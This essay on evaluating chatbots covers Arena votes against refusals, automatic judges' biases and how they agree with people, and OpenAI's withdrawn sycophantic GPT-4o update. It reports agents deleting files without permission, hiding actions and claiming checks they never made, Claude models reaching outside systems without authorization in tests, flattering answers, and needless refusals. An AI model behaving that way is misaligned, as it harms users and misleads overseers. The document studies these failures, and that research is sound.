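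So voters were somewhat more tolerant of refusals when the request looked dangerous, but they still chose the other answer about four times as often as the refusal. This apparent tolerance may arise partly because both models are more likely to refuse a flagged request, and a voter who sees two refusals has little reason to choose between them. Pasch also breaks the results down by type of content, but this breakdown may contain an error, because the percentages for sexual and violent prompts are identical, as are those for two categories of illegal content.

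People also seem to dislike refusals outside Arena. A model can refuse a request once and answer a nearly identical one the next time, largely by chance. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this variation to compare how often users in logs of real conversations sent another message after a refusal and after an answer. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and user group with enough data for precise estimates, a refusal lowered the chance that the user would continue by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, it had no clear effect. A company that wants to keep its users therefore has some reason to make its models refuse less, regardless of the leaderboard.

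The penalty for technical refusals is also a problem, because admitting ignorance is often the honest response. In the experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with made-up ones and least satisfied with refusals. When refusals were infrequent, adding an explanation raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91.

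Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had people rate how ethically appropriate a chatbot's responses were. The type of response, such as a flat refusal or partial help, accounted for about 22% of the variation in these ratings, while the user's intent accounted for 0.04%. A rating of ethical appropriateness may therefore be a poor guide to whether the answer could help someone do harm.

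### Automatic judges prefer a different kind of refusal

Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, then gave the same pairs of answers to two automatic judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. Ethical refusals won 31% of the time with GPT-4o and 27% with Llama, compared with 8% among people.

These figures exaggerate the difference, because the automatic judges rarely called ties. On normal answers, people called a tie 31% of the time, GPT-4o 9% and Llama 3%. Fewer ties leave more wins and losses to share out. Ethical refusals lost about as often with GPT-4o (50%) as with people (51%), and more often with Llama (58%). Counting a tie as half a win makes the comparison fairer:

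| Kind of answer | Arena voters | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 51.5% | 50.5% | 51.5% |
| Technical refusal | 35.5% | 34.0% | 28.5% |
| Ethical refusal | 28.5% | 40.5% | 34.5% |

On this measure, the two automatic judges favoured ethical refusals by 12 and 6 points more than people did, a much smaller gap than the fourfold difference in wins. But people scored ethical refusals lower than technical ones, while both automatic judges scored them higher. Pasch suspects that developers' safety training taught these models to treat ethical refusals as good behaviour, although the data can't show the cause.

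Pasch doesn't conclude that either side is right. An automatic judge may also respond to ethical language more than to the risk itself. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a test in which models were asked in Telugu how to run a deepfake advertising campaign without the permission of the person it imitated. One model gave step-by-step instructions and added a short section on ethics. The automatic judge accepted the answer because it discussed ethics.

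### Unsafe according to whom?

Researchers can ask people whether an answer is safe instead of which answer they prefer. But this requires raters to agree on what counts as unsafe, and refusals on safety grounds already divided raters in MultiPref. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo and colleagues (2023) collected more than 2.5 million safety ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations to study this kind of disagreement. The study's design is still useful, though the chatbots are long out of date.

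Most safety datasets have a few ratings per item, but in one part of DICES, 123 people each judged the same 350 conversations. According to *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024), the creators balanced the raters by gender, race and age. They asked the raters about harm, bias, misinformation, political content and violations of safety policy.

An invented example shows why a small panel isn't enough. Suppose a chatbot tells a joke about immigrants. Among people born in the country, who make up 80% of the population, 10% call the joke unsafe. Among immigrants, 60% do. Overall,

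0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%

A random panel of three would label the joke safe about 90% of the time, even though most of the people it is about disagree. Arena has a similar problem because it gives a vote from someone the joke demeans the same weight as a vote from someone it doesn't affect.

A comparison between groups of raters can be imprecise even with millions of ratings if few people gave them. Suppose two groups of 25 raters judge the same conversations, and the share that each rater calls unsafe has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points within each group. Each group's average then has a standard error of 20/√25 = 4 points, and the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 5.7 points. A gap of 8 points could easily be due to chance, however many conversations each person rated.

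Aroyo and colleagues add that it is still hard to tell sincere differences in belief from careless rating and badly designed questions. This matters for safety because a developer who dismisses a minority's objections as noise may miss a real harm, but acting on every objection will produce a chatbot that refuses far too much.

### Failures that few voters see

Voters may never see a rare dangerous answer, even if they would all agree that it is dangerous. Suppose a model recommends a dangerously wrong dose of medicine in one answer out of 10,000. With the 4,262 votes that Gemini 4 Carbon had in late November, there would be a 65% chance that no voter had seen such an answer. If one voter did see it and chose the other model, the score would fall by about a tenth of a point. Yet a model that answers ten million questions a day would make this mistake about a thousand times a day.

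To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 answers with no failures, and someone who can recognize a wrong dose has to check them all. Testers can reduce this work by targeting risky questions, for example by asking only about medicines with a narrow safe range, whereas Arena's visitors ask whatever they like.

Serious failures can be very rare. In 2026 Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. That is one in 47,000 transcripts, though the rate in ordinary use could be very different. A fourth incident was in a set of transcripts that the search missed. These failures harmed outsiders, who would not have been among the people voting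 on the model's work.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o that had done well with users in tests, then withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, as Arena votes sometimes do.

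Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests and A/B tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, a small number of users try the new version, and the company compares the results with those from the old one. The comparison uses thumbs-up rates, patterns of use and people's choices between two answers shown side by side, so part of the evidence closely resembled an Arena vote.

Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh a few testers' impressions against good results from users. It trusted the users and later called this "the wrong call".

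OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI recognized that this could endanger their mental health. The company changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

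In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone who is angry with his brother may like a reply that takes his side, and regret it only after sending a cruel message. OpenAI also pointed out that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users.

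OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a harmful personality as reasons to stop a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to experts' hands-on impressions and let volunteers try some models earlier.

OpenAI published no figures from the A/B tests, so outsiders can't tell how strongly people preferred the update or whether a longer test would have changed the result. The votes may have accurately reflected what people preferred, but the company was wrong to treat that preference as evidence that the model was fit to release.

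### What an agent does before its last message

A voter may be satisfied with an agent because he doesn't know what it did. Suppose he asks an agent to speed up a slow computer. The agent deletes his old photographs and reports that it has removed "temporary files", and the computer runs faster. He might vote for that agent over one that stopped to ask about the photographs.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent went beyond its task and took steps to hide what it was doing. The list can't show how common such behaviour is, but voters can't take into account actions that are hidden from them.

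Arena now tests some aspects of safety without votes. On 3 December 2026 it published its first safety leaderboard for agents, which covers 15 models that anyone can download. According to 凤凰网科技 (2026), a Chinese technology news site, Arena chose 735 dangerous requests involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy from 180,000 real conversations. Arena gave each model each request five times in an isolated environment with no internet access, and other models judged whether the model had helped.

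On average, models complied in about 15% of runs. The rate ranged from 3.6% for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash. Models that began by using a tool went on to comply 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for those that first replied in words. In 29.5% of cases, the model took some action before finally refusing, so someone who read only the last message would have seen just the refusal.

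A single attempt can also be misleading. M3.1 Flash complied at least once in five attempts on 68.3% of the requests. If the chance of compliance had been 44.2% on every attempt at every request, that figure would have been about 95%. The model must therefore have consistently refused some requests and repeatedly complied with others. An Arena voter normally sees one attempt at one request and can't tell whether it is one the model consistently refuses or one it repeatedly complies with.

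The leaderboard is a preview. Arena has not yet tested closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini in this way, and the tests included no person who could argue with the agent after it refused.

Arena's Alignment Index, introduced on 8 October 2026, includes closed models and focuses more on ordinary work than on criminal requests. It tracks unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive claims of having completed a task. Arena (2026) compared 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions with real users and found that newer generations did better. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers, but even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have made checks they had not made.

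The index uses records of what agents did during a session, whereas a vote in the text arena records only which answer a person preferred. Arena computes its agent rankings from signals in these sessions. It updated the signals and their definitions on 18 November, so later scores may not be comparable with those from October. Someone also has to decide what counts as an unauthorized action. If a user writes "tidy up this folder", for example, it is debatable whether the agent may delete duplicates.

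Sessions with real users show how agents behave in everyday work, but they are still a sample. The 90,000 sessions average about 3,300 per model. A model with no serious failures in 3,300 sessions could still fail seriously in almost one session in a thousand.

The menu in Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) lists alignment as a separate ranking beside coding, work and chat. That doesn't prove that votes contain no information about safety, since Arena also ranks coding separately. But if the main text ranking measured alignment well, the same models should do well on both. Of the three models that Arena named as high scorers on alignment, only Claude Opus 5.5 was in the top ten for text in late November. This is weak evidence, because the rankings cover different tasks and several new models arrived between their dates.

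Prolific, the company behind HUMAINE, has built a separate alignment test, described in *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026). It puts models through 904 scenarios with conflicting instructions, simulated tools or pressure that grows over several turns. A model that behaves well in a pleasant six-turn chat may behave badly when being honest would mean failing its task.

### The case for listening to users

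Users' judgments are still relevant to safety. OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem with GPT-4o, and user feedback after release helped reveal it. Arena's voters were also less hostile to refusals when a request looked dangerous. Among the PRISM participants who mentioned guardrails, about two thirds wanted them. People often notice harm to themselves if they have enough time and a way to report it.

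Users are also well placed to notice unnecessary refusals, which can cause harm too. A nurse may need to know which dose of a drug is lethal, and a teenager may need frank information about contraception. If a test counted only how often a model complied with dangerous requests, a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. The test therefore also needs a matching set of legitimate requests, and the people who make such requests can say which refusals were unreasonable.

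There is also the political objection that developers, who write the rules about what their models refuse, may impose their own morals on hundreds of millions of people in the name of safety. Pasch warns that automatic judges could entrench these rules, because developers use them both to test models and to train new ones. If the judges reward refusals that users find patronizing, each generation of models could learn the same caution from the last, and users would have little chance to object.

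This is a good argument for giving the public a say in the rules, especially about jokes, religion or sex, where much of the disagreement is about values. It is a weaker argument for doing so through Arena's votes. The fraudster wasn't voting on what the rule about scam messages should be, and he might well support a ban if his own mother were a target. A public panel could consider the interests of pensioners as well as users when deciding what models should refuse.

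Someone would still have to check whether the models follow the panel's rules. Suppose the panel decides that agents must never delete files without permission. Whether an agent obeys is then a question of fact, which evaluators can answer by examining what happened to the files, including in sessions where the user was satisfied.

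## What does it mean for an automatic judge to agree with humans?

Reading thousands of agent sessions or comparing hundreds of models takes more people than most evaluators can afford to hire, so they often use an automatic judge, a language model that picks the better of two answers or scores a single answer. Arena's safety leaderboard for agents, for example, uses such judges. Developers usually justify the substitution by reporting how often the judge agrees with human labels, but how to interpret that figure depends heavily on how often people agree with each other.

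### Where "over 80% agreement" came from

The practice took hold in 2023 with *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. The researchers recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare six models' answers to the 80 two-part questions in MT-Bench, and had GPT-4 compare the same answers. They defined agreement as the chance that a random judge of one type and a random judge of another give the same verdict on a random question. For the first part of each question, the results were:

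| Votes included | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| Only those that name a winner | 85% | 81% | 50% |

The paper's figure of "over 80% agreement" comes from the second row, which leaves out more than a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people. GPT-4 saw each pair of answers in both orders, and if its choice changed with the order, the researchers counted a tie. The second row excludes these ties as well as the cases where somebody couldn't choose. Even among the remaining votes, agreement ranged from about 70% for evenly matched models to nearly 100% for models far apart in quality. The lower figure is more relevant to the leading models on a leaderboard, because they are close together.

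The same judge can also score differently on a different mix of items. *SpeechCritic* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to compare recordings of speech. The model matched the majority of three listeners on 82% of the pairs where they were unanimous, but on only 52% of those where they split two to one. Its overall figure of 70% would be higher in a test with fewer split pairs.

### Beating people by ignoring the minority

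In both rows of the MT-Bench table, GPT-4 agreed with people more often than people agreed with each other. That doesn't make it a better judge than they were. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A and 30% prefer answer B on every item. Two random people both choose A 49% of the time and both choose B 9% of the time, so they agree on 58% of items. A judge that always picks A agrees with a random person 70% of the time, so it appears to beat human raters even though it never picks the minority's answer. A judge that chose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, as people do, would agree with a random person only 58% of the time.

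If a share p of people hold the majority view, the first judge's lead over people is

p − [p² + (1 − p)²] = (1 − p)(2p − 1)

The lead is zero when people are unanimous or evenly split, and peaks at 12.5 percentage points when they split 75 to 25.

"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" explains in an appendix how a judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs agrees, but a judge that picks A agrees with two of the three people. The paper therefore also reports how often a person agreed with the majority, which was 90% with ties excluded, and treats this as the upper limit for any judge. GPT-4's 85% agreement with people was above the 81% agreement between two people but below that limit.

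Averaging ratings also raises correlations. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) compared an automatic judge's correlation with the average rating of 16 experts to the correlations between pairs of individual experts. The judge's correlation was much higher, and the paper takes this as a sign that the judge follows expert opinion more consistently than one expert follows another. But an average is easier to match than one person's ratings, because individual quirks partly cancel out. If every pair of experts had a correlation of 0.50, a seventeenth expert with that same correlation to each of them would have a correlation of 0.69 with their average.

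### Giving people the same test

A fairer method is to compare each person's ratings with the combined ratings of everyone else. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, did this for three software tasks. In one, six people had rated how well 400 short notes explained the reason for a change to a program. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.78 when each person was compared with the combined rating of the other five, and 0.75 when GPT-4 was compared with the combined rating of all six. Agreement among the six people was 0.69, which made GPT-4 seem better than the human raters when its score was compared with that figure instead.

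On all three tasks, the best judge from the original research scored below the held-out person overall, though on one task the gap could have been due to chance. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, did not consistently do better.

Automatic judges seemed to do especially well on the items that people disputed most. A study by He and colleagues showed that the way researchers select such items can produce this result. When researchers select items because two raters disagreed on them, those two necessarily show poor agreement, and a third rater who played no part in the selection looks better by comparison. To test this, they put a human rater in the judge's place and selected the descriptions of Java code on which the other two raters disagreed. The human rater led the other two by 0.48, while GPT-4-turbo led them by only 0.26 on the same descriptions.

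Agreement among automatic judges can't replace comparing them with people. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 judges with people on material in eight languages, mostly using subjective criteria. On those criteria, the judges agreed with each other as much as people did, but they agreed with people at only 58% to 66% of the level of agreement among people. Most of this gap disappeared on the one criterion with a checkable answer, which suggests that the judges had common preferences that differed from people's.

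*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) describes a similar check that Arena ran in 2026. Twelve models judged 1,460 battles, and even where all twelve chose the same answer, the voter had chosen it only 60.6% of the time. The models may share a bias. But if Arena's visitors would split 61 to 39 on those battles, a judge that always picked the majority's choice would also agree with the voter about 61% of the time. Nobody can tell which explanation is right, because each battle has only one vote.

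### The right choices in the wrong order

Many developers care more about the final ranking of models than about the individual verdicts behind it. A judge can misjudge many items and still rank the models correctly, because disagreements cancel out when they favour each model equally often, as they do between two pools of human raters. A judge can also rank the models wrongly despite judging individual items well, even if it picks the majority's choice every time.

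Suppose that on 60% of prompts, 55% of people prefer model X to model Y. On the other 40% of prompts, 90% of people prefer Y. Across all votes, X wins

0.6 × 55% + 0.4 × 10% = 37%

so people put Y first. The judge picks X on 60% of the prompts and puts X first, because it counts a narrow majority as much as an overwhelming one. It agrees with a random person 69% of the time, while two random people agree 63% of the time. It would pass the usual test and still reverse the ranking.

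*DSArena* compared judges with people in both ways. Three models judged 500 pairs of data-analysis reports on which users had already voted, and the researchers then ranked the 12 competing models from each judge's verdicts. The last column below gives the rank correlation between each judge's ranking and the users' ranking.

| Judge | Same choice as the user | Correlation with the users' ranking |
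|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.2% | 0.643 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 66.6% | 0.538 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.2% | 0.455 |

The judges' rates of agreement with humans on individual choices were within a percentage point of each other, but their rankings of the models differed noticeably. Some of this difference may be chance, because each model appeared in only about 83 of the comparisons, and random disagreement on a third of them would typically move its win rate by about 6 points.

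Some of the disagreement followed a pattern. Users chose the report with more figures 70% of the time, while the judges did so 57% of the time on average. The judges more often chose the report whose author had made more tool calls, such as running code. In 37 comparisons, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. The judges chose the more correct report 68% to 78% of the time, while users chose it 41% of the time.

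The judges themselves decided which report was more correct, so the comparison partly tests them against their own opinion. That makes it weak evidence that charts swayed the users. If the judges were right, though, a judge that agreed with users more often would have been worse at recognizing sound analysis.

Han and Kim used a larger sample of 4,000 Arena battles between nine models in which the voter had picked a winner. Their five judges ranged from 0.17 to 0.89 on Kendall's tau, another measure of rank correlation. The two highest scorers were small, cheap models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, while the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.67. The small models agreed more closely with Arena's voters, but this doesn't show that their verdicts were more correct.

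Even the two best judges agreed with individual human votes at a kappa of only about 0.3, partly because they sometimes called ties and the voters in this sample never did. Yet both picked the same winner as the voters for 22 of the 23 pairs of models where the human result was clear. Both made the same mistake on the remaining pair, so a developer who used one judge to check the other would have missed the error.

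### What automatic judges favour

A judge that consistently favours one kind of answer can distort a ranking however many items it sees. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested for a bias towards sycophantic answers. They used 100 prompts that expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" A language model rewrote an answer to each prompt to make it more flattering, then rewrote the result to remove the flattery. Both versions had therefore been rewritten, and they differed mainly in how much they agreed with the user.

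Three people judged each pair, and the majority preferred the flattering version about half the time. Automatic judges preferred it about 75% to 85% of the time. At those rates, a judge must disagree with the human majority on at least about a quarter of the pairs.

The judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. The human figure also calls for caution, because these raters were reading replies to somebody else's opinion. Arena's voters, who ask their own questions, leaned towards the more agreeable answer. The four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured flattery about as often as the study's human raters did, so automatic scorers differ in how much they favour sycophancy.

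A judge's bias toward an answer's position is easy to reduce. Han and Kim's judges changed their verdict in 11% to 22% of battles when the two answers swapped places, which is why researchers commonly ask twice, once in each order, and count a contradiction as a tie. Asking twice doesn't reduce a judge's bias toward models from its own company. Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Flash-Lite all favoured their own company's models more than human voters did, while Haiku favoured them less.

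Automatic judges also disagree with each other, and Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined why in *JudgeProfile*. They had 21 models judge 50,013 pairs of answers overall and on 87 separate attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. They set aside two judges that were heavily influenced by the order of the answers. When two of the remaining judges picked different winners, the two still agreed on 86% of the attribute comparisons where both gave a stable verdict. For example, the 19 judges split 11 to 8 over two home-workout plans, but all 19 rated one plan as more specific, and all 18 with a stable verdict on insight rated the other as more insightful. They apparently disagreed about which quality mattered more.

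This explanation works less well for factual accuracy. Judges who picked different winners agreed on which answer was more accurate only 64% of the time, so some of them must have been wrong.

Cao and colleagues then kept each judge's attribute verdicts and recalculated its overall choices with weights fitted to a set of reference labels. Average agreement with those labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0% on pairs not used in the fitting, although the attribute verdicts had not changed. Part of any agreement figure therefore depends on whether a judge's priorities match those of whoever supplied the labels.

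*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) tested the same judge on 1,600 news summaries that both experts and crowdworkers had rated. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings, depending on the criterion, and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers' ratings. Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the others, so the crowdworkers weren't answering at random. But their ratings depended on which article was summarized and hardly at all on which system had summarized it, so the ratings were little use for ranking the systems.

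The two groups also worked under different conditions, because the experts saw each other's scores before a second round. The three automatic judges in Jha's study agreed more with crowdworkers than with experts.

### Predicting how people will split

If people disagree, a judge could forecast the split instead of naming a winner. Researchers then need a score that rewards an honest forecast. One is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability of A and what a person did, counted as 1 for choosing A and 0 for choosing B. Lower is better. When 70% of people choose A, the average scores are:

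| Forecast for A | Brier score | Agreement if the judge names the likelier answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.30 | 70% |
| 70% | 0.21 | 70% |
| 50% | 0.25 | No likelier answer |

Agreement can't distinguish the first two judges, but the Brier score ranks the accurate forecast first and the overconfident one last, below an uninformative one. Log loss is harsher because its penalty for a forecast of 100% becomes infinite if even one person chooses B. For marks from 1 to 5, researchers can use the ranked probability score, which penalizes a forecast of 4 less than a forecast of 1 when the person gives a 5.

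In *Human-Residual Steering*, Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026) trained a small correction to a judge's internal calculations, using individual people's ratings instead of averages. They measured the gap between the judge's predicted spread of ratings and the actual spread with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 0.83 for distributions that don't overlap. Across 14 tests, the average distance for their main judge fell from 0.565 to 0.352. A simpler approach, adjusting only the judge's final probabilities, achieved most of that improvement, with the best such method reaching 0.377. Retraining the judge itself, the approach of *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025), came closer to the human ratings but required training about 88 times as many parameters.

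When few people rate each item, even the best judge's average distance from the recorded split will be above zero. If the true split is 70 to 30 and three people vote, the recorded split can only be 3–0, 2–1, 1–2 or 0–3, so even a perfect forecast would have an average distance of about 0.19. A useful comparison would be how well one panel of three people predicts the next panel's split.

Human labels can also misrepresent what people think when raters can give only one answer. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) consider raters who find both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable labels for a comment. If people tend to pick "toxic" when in doubt and the judge tends to pick "not toxic", they will appear to disagree even if both would mark either label as reasonable. The researchers suggest asking raters for every answer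 they consider reasonable. In the final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, they tested nine models on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen using the usual single-answer labels performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by the researchers' method.
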